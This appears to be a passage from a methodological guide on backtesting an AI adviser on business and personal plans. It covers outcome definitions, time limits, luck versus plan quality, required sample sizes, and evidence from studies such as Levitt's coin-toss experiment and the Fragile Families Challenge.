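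Numbers attached to a plan can leak the result, just as its text can. *PHBench* includes each product maker's follower count, but the researchers collected these counts in 2026, not at launch. Makers whose products did well have presumably gained followers since then. The Nigerian study has a milder version of this problem, because researchers measured the entrants' reasoning ability, memory and perseverance in follow-up surveys, when the winners already knew they had won. McKenzie and Sansone assume that these traits stay stable for a year or two, which is plausible for scores on a reasoning test but less certain for people's answers about how easily they give up.

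The best evidence of when a plan was written is a copy that the owner could not change afterwards, such as a file submitted to a competition. A tester who has only a current web page can look for an archived copy from the right year, and should leave the plan out if there isn't one. Removing obvious clues to the outcome from a later version, as Qu did with stock-market symbols, is a weaker safeguard because it doesn't restore text that the owner has rewritten.

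### One café, several outcome labels

After collecting the plans, the tester has to decide which ones succeeded. Suppose a cook opened a café in June 2015 using $60,000 of savings. It earned the cook $30,000 a year for four years, after all other bills. In June 2019 the lease ended, and the cook closed the café and sold the equipment for $15,000. The cook's old job would have paid $42,000 a year.

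| Definition of success | Label for this café |
|---|---|
| Sold anything | Success |
| Still trading after three years | Success |
| Still trading after five years | Failure |
| Made money for the owner overall | Success, by $75,000 |
| Raised venture capital, listed or sold for a large sum | Failure |
| Paid more than the owner's old job | Failure, by $93,000 |

Whether an adviser was right to endorse a plan depends on how success is defined. In the review by Jafari and colleagues, 19 of the 57 studies defined success by a company's final status, such as an acquisition or a stock-market listing. Another 13 used a funding round, and six used survival or something close to it. Two studies tried to predict financial distress, which the review illustrates with "bankruptcy or acquisition within 12 months". The sale of a company can therefore count as a success in one study and as a sign of trouble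 in another. Both classifications can be reasonable, since some founders sell to make a lot of money and others sell to avoid closing.

The choice of success measure changes the results considerably, even within a single set of companies. Of the ventures Howell studied, 34% survived, 24% raised outside investment after the competition, 20% had at least ten employees and 3% were acquired or listed. Howell counted a venture as surviving if it had at least one employee besides the founder on LinkedIn, so a healthy one-person business would count as a failure. Howell admits that this measure is not ideal but considers a working website a worse one, because websites often stay online after the company has closed.

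Funding is a popular definition of success because databases record it, but it is a poor guide to whether a business works. Of 144 MIT ventures that reached regular sales, 71 had no money from professional investors. A tester who used investment as the label would mark about half of these businesses as failures and penalise an adviser for endorsing them. In each half of Qu's test sample, 42 of the 48 successes had raised late funding rounds, while 129 of the 150 failures had shown no traction and the other 21 were recorded as closed. Results from this sample are mainly about attracting investors, so they are of little use to someone opening a café.

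Leaving out the 53% of companies in Qu's pool that fitted neither label raises the share of successes from 4% to almost 9%. It probably also makes the test easier, because the remaining companies did either very well or very badly. Such a rule might also leave out cases like the cook's café, which paid its bills for four years and then closed, even though many real plans end that way.

### How long to wait

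Every definition of success needs a time limit, which should give each plan the same number of years. Howell checked survival in August 2016 for all the ventures, so one that competed in 2007 had nine years to fail and one from 2015 had about a year. A single checking date makes recent ventures look better on survival and worse on outcomes that take years, such as a large sale. *VCBench* (2025), a benchmark of startup founders, makes recent companies look worse in this way, since a company founded in 2017 had less time to succeed than one founded in 2012. The MIT data have a similar problem, because Scott and colleagues collected results in the summer of 2014 for ventures that had joined as late as 2012.

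The right time limit varies by industry. Scott and colleagues chose not to use survival as a measure of success, partly because life-science companies tend to take longer to fail than web companies. A three-year survival limit could therefore favour an adviser who endorses every biotech plan. Short limits can also misclassify companies when the recorded date differs from the real one. *PHBench* gives companies 18 months after launch to raise their Series A, but investors typically close a deal one to three months before announcing it, so a deal that closes in month 17 and is announced in month 19 counts as a failure.

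McKenzie and Sansone had results from three and five years after the Nigerian competition and used the three-year results. Fewer people had answered the five-year survey, which also took place during Nigeria's worst economic performance in thirty years. They add that the entrants had written their plans for a three-year period, which is the most persuasive reason because it comes from the plans themselves. Testers who choose the period after seeing the results could pick whichever one favours the adviser they prefer, and leaving out a recession removes a risk that real owners face. It would be better to set the period before seeing the results, based on the period the plan covers, and to report results for other periods as well.

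### Success and the next-best option

The cook's café made $75,000 over four years, and the old job would have paid $168,000. By most people's standards the café succeeded, but opening it left the cook worse off financially. Endorsing a plan means saying that it is better than whatever the person would do otherwise, but almost every outcome label records only whether the plan succeeded by ordinary standards.

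The difference can be put as a formula. Let p be the chance of success, V what the owner ends up with if the plan succeeds, L what the owner ends up with if it fails, and N the value of the next-best option. Going ahead pays on average when

p·V + (1 − p)·L > N, or p > (N − L) ÷ (V − L)

Suppose a thriving café would leave the cook with $300,000 after four years, a failed one would leave nothing, and the job would pay $168,000. The chance of success has to be above 56%. An inventor who keeps a day job and risks $5,000 on a product that could bring a profit of $45,000 needs only a 10% chance. If both plans have a 20% chance, a good adviser should tell the inventor to go ahead and the cook to stay put. Four out of five such endorsements of inventors would still end in failure, and a tester who looked only at precision would conclude that the adviser was far too generous. (The formula treats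 every dollar alike, and someone who can't afford to lose the money should want better odds.)

Founders who pursue a venture full-time often give up a good alternative. Scott and colleagues cite starting salaries of around $60,000 for MIT graduates with a bachelor's degree and $70,000 to $120,000 for those with graduate degrees. Staff at the mentoring service count it as a success when a client concludes that there is no viable business, but that client appears in the outcome data as someone who never launched.

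Outside help further complicates the comparison. Three years after the Nigerian competition, 94% of grant winners were running a business, compared with 58% of non-winners. An adviser that knew only who had received a grant could have endorsed just the winners and achieved a precision of 94%. McKenzie and Sansone therefore analyse winners and non-winners separately. A tester should do the same, or tell the adviser whether each plan comes with a $50,000 grant.

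The organisers chose 720 of the 1,200 winners by lottery, so researchers can measure the effect of a grant. McKenzie (2015), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, found that winning increased survival, sales, profits and employment. But the judges were asked to identify the firms most likely to succeed, so a firm that would have thrived without a grant still deserved a high score. The lottery also can't show whether an entrant would have been better off taking a job, because it didn't randomly assign people to start a business or work for someone else.

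A backtest can at least ask the two questions separately. If the label is survival after three years, the tester can ask the adviser for the probability that the café will still be trading then, and compare the answers with what happened. The tester can then ask whether the cook should sign the lease, giving the adviser the salary, the savings and the cost of closing early. Where earnings records exist, the tester can check the second answer against what people with similar jobs went on to earn. That only estimates what this cook would have earned, but it is closer to the question the cook asked.

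## Personal plans: what counts as having turned out well

A tester can check most labels for the cook's café against accounts and a closing date. Decisions to leave a job, move abroad, end a relationship or return to study seldom leave such records. Whether they turned out well depends on what the person wanted, and two people may want different things from the same step. One may move to Lisbon to save money, and another to get away from a parent. People's aims also change along the way, sometimes because of the step itself. As with a venture, nobody sees how life would have gone otherwise, and no figure like a salary can measure how leaving a relationship turned out. The tester usually has to take the person's word for the result.

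### Four labels for one decision

Suppose an accountant quit in 2018 to train as a nurse, borrowing $40,000 and hoping to work on a hospital ward by 2022. The accountant left the course in its third year and took a job with a patients' charity. In 2023 a researcher asks how the plan turned out.

| Question | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Did you reach the goal you set? | No, I never qualified | Failure |
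| Do you regret anything about it? | Yes, the debt | Failure |
| How satisfied are you with your life, out of 10? | 8, up from 6 in 2018 | Success |
| Would you make the same choice again? | Yes | Success |

Whether the accountant reached the stated goal is the easiest label to check, and the goal was set before anything had happened. But under this label a change of mind is a failure, and the plan would have counted as a success even if the accountant had become a miserable nurse. Satisfaction can be compared before and after, provided somebody asked in 2018, but it also depends on everything else in a person's life. If the accountant is happier mainly because of a partner met on the course, an adviser gets credit for something nobody could have foreseen.

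A person can regret the debt a decision left them with and still be willing to make the same decision again. Asking whether they would choose it again is closer to what an adviser has to judge than asking about regret, because it covers the whole decision. The weakness of this question is that someone who has given up a career has a motive to believe the sacrifice was worth it.

People's answers about real decisions disagree in much the same way. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt 2020) asked thousands of people about a decision they had faced two months earlier. Their happiness had a correlation of only 0.18 with whether they thought they had decided correctly, and 0.10 with whether they would decide the same way again (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). Even the answers to those last two questions had a correlation of 0.28 with each other.

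The choice of question also changes the base rate. People facing important decisions averaged 0.63 when asked whether they had decided correctly and 0.89 when asked whether they would decide the same way again, where yes counts as 1, no as 0 and anything in between as a half. An adviser who endorsed whatever people had chosen would score 0.89 on the second question without reading the plans. A tester should choose which question to use as the label before seeing any verdicts, and ideally ask people at the start what they would count as success.

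### Advice from a coin

Those answers come from an experiment on a website that Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago and co-author of *Freakonomics*, opened in January 2013. The site offered to settle difficult decisions by tossing a coin. Visitors heard about it through the Freakonomics podcast and blog, Reddit, and articles in the *Financial Times* and *Forbes*. They chose a question from a menu or wrote their own, answered a survey about their happiness and the decision, and could name a friend or relative for Levitt to survey too.

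The site then tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant not making it for at least that long. In about a year the site collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about ending a relationship, 1,203 about returning to study and 893 about starting a business. Outside raters judged these decisions important, unlike other options on the site such as getting a tattoo or going on a diet. Follow-up surveys went out after two and six months.

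Two months after the coin toss, 63% of people had followed the result, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. For important decisions the figure was 56% at both surveys, and getting heads raised the chance of making the change by 11 percentage points. People also predicted their own behaviour poorly. Of those who had been certain they would make a change, only about 80% had done so two months after getting heads, and fewer than half after getting tails.

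Six months after the toss, people who had made an important change were about one point happier on a ten-point scale than people who had not. A plain record of results would show the same gap, so an adviser who endorsed every change would appear to have given good advice. But the people who made changes were already younger, less likely to be married, less educated and on lower incomes, and they may have differed in ways that no survey measured, such as having another job lined up. The record therefore can't show how much of the gap came from making a change and how much came from being in a position to make one.

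Random advice can, because chance alone decides who gets heads. Before the toss, the heads and tails groups are alike on average in every respect, measured or not. If the coin affects happiness only by changing what people do, then

effect of going ahead = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

For important decisions at six months, Levitt estimated the effect at 2.15 points, which implies a gap of about 0.24 points between the heads and tails groups. The estimate is that gap divided by 0.112, because the coin changed the decisions of only about 11 in 100 people and the rest would have done the same thing whichever way it fell. The estimate therefore applies only to people so undecided that a coin could sway them, who are arguably also the people most likely to ask a chatbot.

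| Difference in happiness, in points | Two months | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Important decisions, changed against did not | +0.78 | +1.01 |
| Important decisions, effect estimated from the coin | +0.55 (could be chance) | +2.15 |
| Less important decisions, changed against did not | +0.21 | +0.19 |
| Less important decisions, effect estimated from the coin | −0.07 (could be chance) | −0.08 (could be chance) |

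For the less important decisions, the plain comparison shows a gain that the coin-toss results do not confirm. For the important ones, the coin-toss results suggest that going ahead helped, at least by the six-month mark. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. If so, an adviser could tell undecided people to go ahead more often than they would on their own without over-endorsing their plans.

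The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The estimated effect of quitting a job was 5.2 points, half the scale, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 9.7. The estimate for starting a business was 5.3 points, but it was so uncertain that we can conclude almost nothing from it.

The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, many were already fans of Freakonomics, and all were willing to consult a coin toss about a life decision. They also reported their own happiness, and an earlier working paper, Levitt (2016), compares their answers with those of their friends and relatives. Participants who had followed the coin, according to these friends and relatives, were more likely to return the two-month survey (86% against 80%), which may account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on behaviour. The friends and relatives also reported much the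 same gap in happiness between participants who had made a change and those who had not. But too few of them replied to repeat the coin-based estimate, so the main finding rests on participants' own reports. The coin may also have affected happiness directly, for example if people who got heads but made no change felt bad about it.

A coin toss can show the average effect of going ahead for a group, but not whether any one person's decision turned out well. A tester could still use it to check an adviser by showing the adviser each person's answers from before the toss, then estimating the coin's effect separately for people whose plans the adviser endorsed and people whose plans it rejected. If the advice is good, going ahead should help the first group more. But Levitt's estimate for important decisions had a standard error of 0.65 points with the sample undivided. Splitting the sample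 into equal halves would give the difference between the two estimates a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the test would probably miss any difference smaller than 2.6 points.

### How much anyone can predict

An adviser on personal plans has to predict how part of somebody's life will go. Hundreds of researchers competed to make such predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge, and the results were discouraging. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams used data on 4,242 families with a child born in a large American city around 2000. The data contained 12,942 variables per family, drawn from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine.

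The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. They could see the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest. The organisers scored them with

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions ÷ squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

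so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving every family the same number. The best entries reached 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.19 means that the typical error was about 10% smaller than the error from guessing the average.

The organisers also built a simple benchmark from four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education, all at the child's birth, and the outcome (or something close to it) at age nine. The best entries did only slightly better than this benchmark, and many did worse. The entries' predictions were also much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. For eviction, the errors were large for families who were evicted and small for those who were not.

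Sara McLanahan, who worked on both the family study and the Challenge, thought it too early to tell whether luck or missing variables explained the result, according to Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2020). To find out more, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. One teenager, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and got 1.75. He attended an online school and had spent that term in the basement, where there were video games, which no survey at age nine could have recorded. The researchers didn't find a short list of extra questions that would have fixed the predictions.

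A larger follow-up suggests that the six outcomes the organisers picked were not unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, trained thousands of models for each of 484 outcomes in the same study. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01. Household income was among the most predictable outcomes, with an R² of 0.53, but the single-variable model also scored 0.53.

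If personal plans are this hard to predict, even the best adviser will get a modest score. If half the plans in a test succeed and the best achievable R² is 0.05, no adviser could expect to be right about more than 61 plans in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. With an R² of 0.2, the limit would be 72. An adviser that gave most of these plans a 90% chance would be over-endorsing them, however sensible its reasons sounded. An adviser that was right 58 times in 100 might be close to the best possible, but a tester can tell only by running a simple benchmark on the same plans.

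Plans might be easier to predict than the Challenge outcomes, since they state what the person intends to do and may cover a year instead of six. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) offers some support for this. In that study, 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the best model using survey answers scored 0.76, and the best using government registers of the whole population scored 0.59. Cantrell and colleagues attribute the difference largely to survey questions about whether people intended to have children. However, predicting that people will carry out a plan does not establish whether they will be glad they did.

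Language models have not yet made much difference. The Dutch contest included one, but the advanced models there did no better than classical ones. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) tuned a language model on life histories written out as text, hoping that its general knowledge of people would make up for small samples.

Other researchers have asked general-purpose models to guess how satisfied people are with their lives. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) tested four models on survey profiles from 64 countries and found that they were more accurate in some places than in others. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion but Largely Preserve Its Socioeconomic Structure* (2026) did the same with six newer models, whose guesses varied much less than people's real answers. Both papers tested guesses about the present, which should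 be easier than forecasting satisfaction after a move abroad. A tester with too few follow-up surveys should therefore not use a model to fill in missing satisfaction scores, because it would make unusually happy or unhappy people look closer to average.

### Whose plan it is

Only the people who lived through a personal plan know how it turned out, and they may not want an AI system to grade it. Levitt's participants had to give explicit consent, but the site told them only that they would help researchers understand decision-making. That doesn't obviously cover showing their answers to a commercial chatbot years later. People who post on Reddit about leaving a partner have agreed to even less, and their posts also describe partners who never agreed to any of this.

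The family study obtained consent from adults and, where appropriate, agreement from children. For privacy, Salganik and colleagues withheld genetic and geographic information from the teams. A test can still work without this information when the outcome is a school grade, but removing the places from a plan to move abroad takes away much of what the adviser needs to judge it.

Some predictions may be better left untested even when people have consented. Cantrell and colleagues considered whether predicting each outcome could harm or help many people. They dropped two questions, about whether a teenager had ever liked a girl or a boy as more than a friend, because models that predicted the answers could do harm and the researchers foresaw no matching benefit. A tester could ask the same about plans that reveal an illness, an affair or someone's immigration status.

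The most respectful method is to ask people for their plans and for permission to show them to an AI system, then ask later how things went. But people whose plans went well may be more willing to take part. In the two-month coin survey, Levitt found that among participants whose friends rated them happier than average, those who had made a change were 6 percentage points more likely to respond than those who had not. Among the less happy, the difference was 1.2 points. Levitt estimated that this exaggerated the apparent benefit of making a change by about 10% at two months and 20% at six months. A collection of volunteered plans would probably have the same bias, which would make an adviser that says yes too often look better than it is.

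## How luck separates the result from the quality of the plan

Even in a complete set of plans with carefully labeled outcomes, the results depend a lot on luck. To separate luck from merit, we can define a plan's quality as its probability of success, given what anyone could have known when its owner wrote it. The result is a single draw with that probability. If a café plan has a quality of 20%, about 20 in 100 cafés like it would succeed, but the plan's owner opens only one.

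Quality in this sense depends on the information available. Suppose the council had already announced that it would dig up the street. Someone who had read the notice might give the café a 5% chance, and someone who hadn't might give it 20%. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, trace forecasting errors partly to weak models or missing data and partly to randomness that no amount of data would remove. An adviser's score reflects both, and in a backtest, anything the file doesn't reveal is effectively luck.

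### A success reveals more than a failure

Suppose half of all plans have a 20% chance of success and the other half have a 5% chance. On average, 1,000 plans would turn out as follows.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better plans (20% chance) | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Worse plans (5% chance) | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Before the result is known, a plan has a 50% chance of being one of the better ones. Of the 125 successes, 100 were better plans, so a success raises that chance to 80%. A failure lowers it only to about 46% (400 of 875), because most of the better plans fail too. If an adviser endorsed a café that later closed, the closure is therefore very weak evidence that the endorsement was a mistake.

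Even an adviser who knew the true quality of every plan and endorsed the 500 better ones would have a precision of only 20% and a false positive rate of 46%.

The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well an adviser ranks plans, whatever its cutoff between yes and no. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the adviser goes from endorsing almost no plans to almost all of them. *Perioperative risk scores* explains, in the context of surgery, that for yes/no outcomes the AUC equals the chance that a random case with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a random case without it. The Canadian analysts' 81% for 1989 to 1993 was an AUC, with ties counted as half.

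The AUC of the adviser who knows everything is the chance that it ranks a random success from the table above a random failure, with ties counting as half. In 43% of such pairs the success was the better plan, so the adviser ranks them correctly. In 47% both plans were of the same kind, so they tie. In the remaining 9% the worse plan succeeded, so the adviser ranks them incorrectly. The AUC is therefore about 67%, and no adviser could beat it on these plans except by luck.

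This ceiling rises when plans differ more in their chances of success. In simulations reported in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, the AUC was 0.67 when patients' risks followed a bell curve and 0.83 when they were spread evenly. The Canadian analysts probably scored above 67% because the inventions they saw varied more than the plans in this example. An AUC from one collection of plans is therefore a poor guide to how an adviser would do on another.

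Once weak plans have been screened out, even the best adviser can predict the results of the rest less accurately. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a model by the organisation theorist James March in which each round of selection removes the weakest candidates, leaving survivors so alike that chance decides much of what happens next. This may be one reason the judges' scores in the Nigerian competition hardly predicted success, since most of the plans with known results had already reached the semi-finals.

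### How much of the variation comes from quality

The same reasoning works for any mixture of plans. Let y be 1 if a plan succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let p be its quality. Then

Var(y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

The left side is the total variation in results. The first term on the right is the variation in quality between plans. The second is the variation due to luck, where p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes/no draw with probability p, and E means the average over all plans. If the base rate is m, the total is always m(1 − m).

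Suppose a plan's quality is p, its probability of success, and p averages 0.10 across plans with a standard deviation of 0.08. Then Var(p) is 0.0064 and the total variance of results is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, so quality accounts for about 7% of the variation in results and luck for the other 93%. Martin and colleagues show that luck's share equals 1 − R² for a forecaster who knows quality exactly, so even an adviser with that knowledge would get an R² of only about 0.07 on these plans.

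*A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* uses the same ratio for disease and explains it more intuitively, as the average risk of the people who became ill minus the average risk of those who didn't. In the example where the ratio is 7%, the plans that succeeded had an average quality of 16.4% and the plans that failed averaged 9.3%.

Despite the 7%, quality matters a great deal to anyone choosing between plans. A plan one standard deviation above the average has an 18% chance of success, nine times that of a plan one standard deviation below it. Even so, one result from each would often not be enough to tell which plan was better.

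### How many plans a test needs

With this much luck, comparing two advisers takes a large number of plans. Suppose that in the long run 20% of one adviser's endorsed plans would succeed and 15% of the other's. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when no difference exists. Each adviser then needs roughly this many endorsed plans:

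n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two precisions, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%.

| Precision of the two advisers | Endorsed plans needed for each |
|---|---|
| 20% and 5% | about 70 |
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 20% and 15% | about 900 |
| 20% and 18% | about 6,000 |

An adviser that endorses a third of the plans it reads would have to judge 2,700 to reach 900 endorsements. Few collections are that large. The Canadian analysts endorsed 148 ideas between 1989 and 1993, and Qu's longer procedure endorsed 99 startups. If two advisers with precisions of 20% and 15% each endorsed 100 plans, a test would detect the difference only about 15% of the time. The worse adviser would have the higher measured precision about as often.

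The formula assumes that the two advisers endorse different plans. If both judge the same collection of plans and half of their endorsements are the same, luck in the shared half affects both scores equally, so about 450 endorsements each would be enough.

The formula also assumes that luck affects each plan independently, which is often false. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, found that 52% of the venture-backed computer startups founded in 1983 eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. An adviser who liked computer companies would have looked much better on plans from 1983 than on plans from 1985. Nine hundred plans from one industry and one year provide far less evidence than the formula implies, so a tester should collect plans from many years and kinds of business.

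### The same song in eight worlds

Researchers can release the same song eight times to see how often it succeeds, which nobody can do with a café. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

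The site randomly assigned some visitors to a group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. It assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The experiment measured a song's quality by its downloads in the first group, because those listeners could not copy one another.

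Better songs did better on average, but the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second version of the experiment, the worlds listed the songs in order of popularity, which gave visitors a stronger signal of what others liked. This made success more unequal and harder to predict. A follow-up experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed 12,207 participants a false ranking in which the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

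These differences between worlds could not have come from the songs or from the kind of people who heard them, so no expert could have predicted them. Salganik, Dodds and Watts suggest that experts fail to spot hits for this reason, not because they are incompetent. They acknowledge that their market was artificial, though they think people influence one another even more in real markets. A café is different from a song, and much of its luck comes from things like rents and roadworks. Still, customers who choose the busier of two cafés behave much like the site's visitors.

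### When a bigger success means a worse plan

In the model with two kinds of plan, a success always makes it more likely that the plan was good. When results vary in size, however, a larger success can indicate lower quality than a smaller one. Denrell and Liu (2012) modelled performers whose results depend partly on merit and partly on how strongly early success leads to more success, as when a hit song gets more airplay. According to *A normative theory of luck*, if performers differ more in the strength of this feedback than in merit, the most successful are mainly those whose early luck was amplified. The second-best performers then have the highest expected merit.

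The paper illustrates this with an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard chart from 1980 to 2008. Acts that reached the Top 20 could expect their next single to peak between 40th and 45th place. Acts that peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position for their next single.

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 steady café plans make a modest profit and one grows into a national chain. Of 1,000 bold plans, 100 make a modest profit and ten become chains. Bold plans produce ten of the 11 chains, but a steady plan is nearly three times as likely to make money. A tester who counted only chains as successes would give a higher score to an adviser that recommended bold plans, even though that would be bad advice for a cook who needs to earn a living.

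Discarding the most extreme successes would not reliably solve the problem, because the misleading results may not be the most extreme ones. *A normative theory of luck* found that among moderately highly cited academic papers, more citations could go with lower impact as rated by academics. It is safer to choose an outcome label that matches what the plan's owner wanted.

### Founders and investors who succeed again

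If results were pure luck, someone who had succeeded once would be no more likely than anyone else to succeed the next time. Gompers and colleagues tested this on 8,753 founders who joined venture-backed companies between 1986 and 2000, counting a company as a success if it went public or filed to do so by the end of 2007. Other things being equal, founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of succeeding again, compared with 21% for first-time founders and 22% for founders who had failed before.

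In the two-kinds model, if founders kept the same quality from one venture to the next, their chance of success would be 12.5% for a first venture, 17% after a success and just under 12% after a failure. Here too, a success would change the odds noticeably and a failure would hardly change them.

The founders' figures also give a rough estimate of quality's share of the variation in results. If each founder's chance of success stays the same and one venture's result doesn't affect the next, that share equals the success rate after a success minus the rate after a failure. This is 30% minus 22%, or 8%, close to the 7% in the invented example. The real share could be higher, because the estimate leaves out differences in quality between the same founder's plans, or lower, because a first success may itself make a second more likely.

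Gompers and colleagues acknowledge that customers and skilled employees may prefer a founder with a successful record, which would help the next company even if the first success had been luck. But they argue that skill also plays a part, particularly in choosing which industry to enter and when. Founders who had chosen a good industry and year for their first company tended to do so again, even after the researchers allowed for differences between industries. A long boom in one industry might explain some of this, since more than half of later ventures were in the same industry as the first. However, a 2009 draft of the paper reports that founders' first and second ventures began more than five years apart on average, and few booms last that long.

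Investors' records suggest a larger role for luck. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2020) found that one extra stock-market listing among a venture capital firm's first ten investments predicted a listing rate 1.6 percentage points higher on its later investments, against an average of about 20%. Roughly half of this advantage disappeared when they compared investments made in the same year, state, industry and stage.

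Investors' early success came largely from being in the right place at the right time, which they could not repeat at will. When successful investment firms moved into new industries and regions, they chose no better than other firms, according to the 2018 working paper. Most of their remaining advantage came from gaining access to more deals and shifting towards later funding rounds, where it is easier to tell which companies will succeed. So good timing seems to be a repeatable skill for founders but not for investors, perhaps because a founder knows one industry well.

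Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, found even less sign of skill. They took the funding records of 26,522 startups and 8,249 investors and replaced each investment with a random one from the same year, industry and region, repeating this 1,000 times. The real portfolios were no more likely than the random ones to have very high results, and even the best investors did no better than the top performers in a group that large would be expected to do by chance. Real portfolios were about two percentage points less likely to fail completely.

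This test could easily miss skill that matters. Suppose each investor backs ten companies, and investors' long-run success rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 2 points. An investor one standard deviation above the average would have a 12% success rate, 1.5 times the 8% of an investor one standard deviation below. But luck alone would spread the ten-company success rates with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, and adding the differences in skill would raise it only to about 9.7, so the two distributions would look almost identical.

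The random portfolios also contain only companies that some investor had chosen to fund. If all investors were equally good at turning down hopeless plans, the test would not detect that ability, which is the one that matters most for over-endorsement. Knicker and colleagues warn against concluding that individual investors lack skill. They had no data on actual returns, and measured each investment by the size of the company's next funding round relative to the current one.

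Following the same people over time is a more sensitive test of skill. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, assembled records on more than 100,000 people at American venture capital firms. Investments by people with five earlier successes were about 7 percentage points more likely to succeed, 47% above the average. Jackson and Strebulaev also cite an earlier finding that which investor sat on a startup's board accounted for 12% of the variation in whether it went public. Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Is a VC Partnership Greater than the Sum of its Partners?*, found differences even between partners investing at the same firm at the same time, so part of this skill seems to belong to individuals.

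But Jackson and Strebulaev also provide some of the best evidence that status helps. They compared venture capitalists who had just made the Midas List, *Forbes* magazine's annual list of the top 100, with those who had just missed it. Relative to those who missed it, those who made it went on to have a success rate about 10% above the average. The gain came from new investments rather than companies they had already backed, which suggests that being on the list got them into better deals.

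The evidence for skill and the evidence for luck conflict less than they seem to. A founder's skill persists from one venture to the next, but its effect on any single result is modest compared with that of luck, and early luck can bring advantages that later look like skill. An adviser shown a founder's record can reasonably predict success from it, whether the record reflects talent or reputation. To find out whether the adviser can judge the plan itself, the tester should also test it on the same plans with the founder's history removed.

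Other facts about a founder may be just as informative. *Serial Entrepreneurs and the Macroeconomy* (De Vera, Félix and colleagues, 2025) attributes the better performance of repeat founders' firms largely to the founders' education and ability and to lower debt. An adviser could learn some of this from an application form before the business opened.

### What a tester can do about luck

The most dependable remedy is to collect many plans, since luck averages out unless the same luck affects them all. Exposing an adviser who is much too optimistic takes far fewer plans than separating two similar advisers, provided that the adviser states probabilities. If an adviser gives a 60% chance to plans whose real chance is 20%, about 15 such plans would reveal the error at least 80% of the time. If the adviser only said yes to the same 15 plans, the results would reveal much less, because a yes might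 mean only that the gamble is worth taking.

Probabilities also let the tester learn from the plans an adviser would have rejected. An adviser who says 20% and 5% in the two-kinds example can be exactly right about both groups while failing to predict most of the individual successes. Martin and colleagues describe a real example, an earlier model that predicted how widely links would spread on Twitter. It explained only about 34% of the variation between individual posts, but when posts were grouped, its average predictions matched the actual averages almost perfectly. Luck still affects the results, though, so a small test can't distinguish a 20% chance from a 15% one.

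A third option is to score plans on intermediate results. If the cook's plan assumes 80 customers a day, a count over the first three months tests that assumption directly, and the good and bad days partly cancel out. The count also comes before a rent rise or a new rival can affect the business. But an intermediate result is useful only if the plan's final success depends on it.

Early funding, for example, may be a poor outcome label. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, studied how one venture capital investor had scored potential deals. The team scores best explained which startups raised at least $1 million, but did not explain larger funding rounds or eventual success. The market and product scores were more informative about those outcomes. A tester who used raising $1 million as the label might therefore favour advisers that give heavy weight to the founding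 team.

Early luck can also affect later results. A café that happens to have a sunny first summer builds up savings that help it survive a bad winter, so it may outlast an equally good café that opened in the rain. If the adviser also sees the early results, the test no longer measures how well it judges the plan alone. Martin and colleagues call using early results "peeking", and point out that it amounts to predicting that something will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today. The cook has to decide before opening, and so needs a prediction based only on the plan.

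Finally, the tester can look for cases in which chance decided who went ahead, as it partly did in Levitt's coin-toss study of personal decisions. A lottery that decided which business plans went ahead would be ideal, but examples are hard to find. The Nigerian lottery decided only who received a grant. The Midas List comparison is fairly close to random, but Jackson and Strebulaev had to reconstruct the ranking, and they correctly predicted which American investors were on the list only about 60% of the time.

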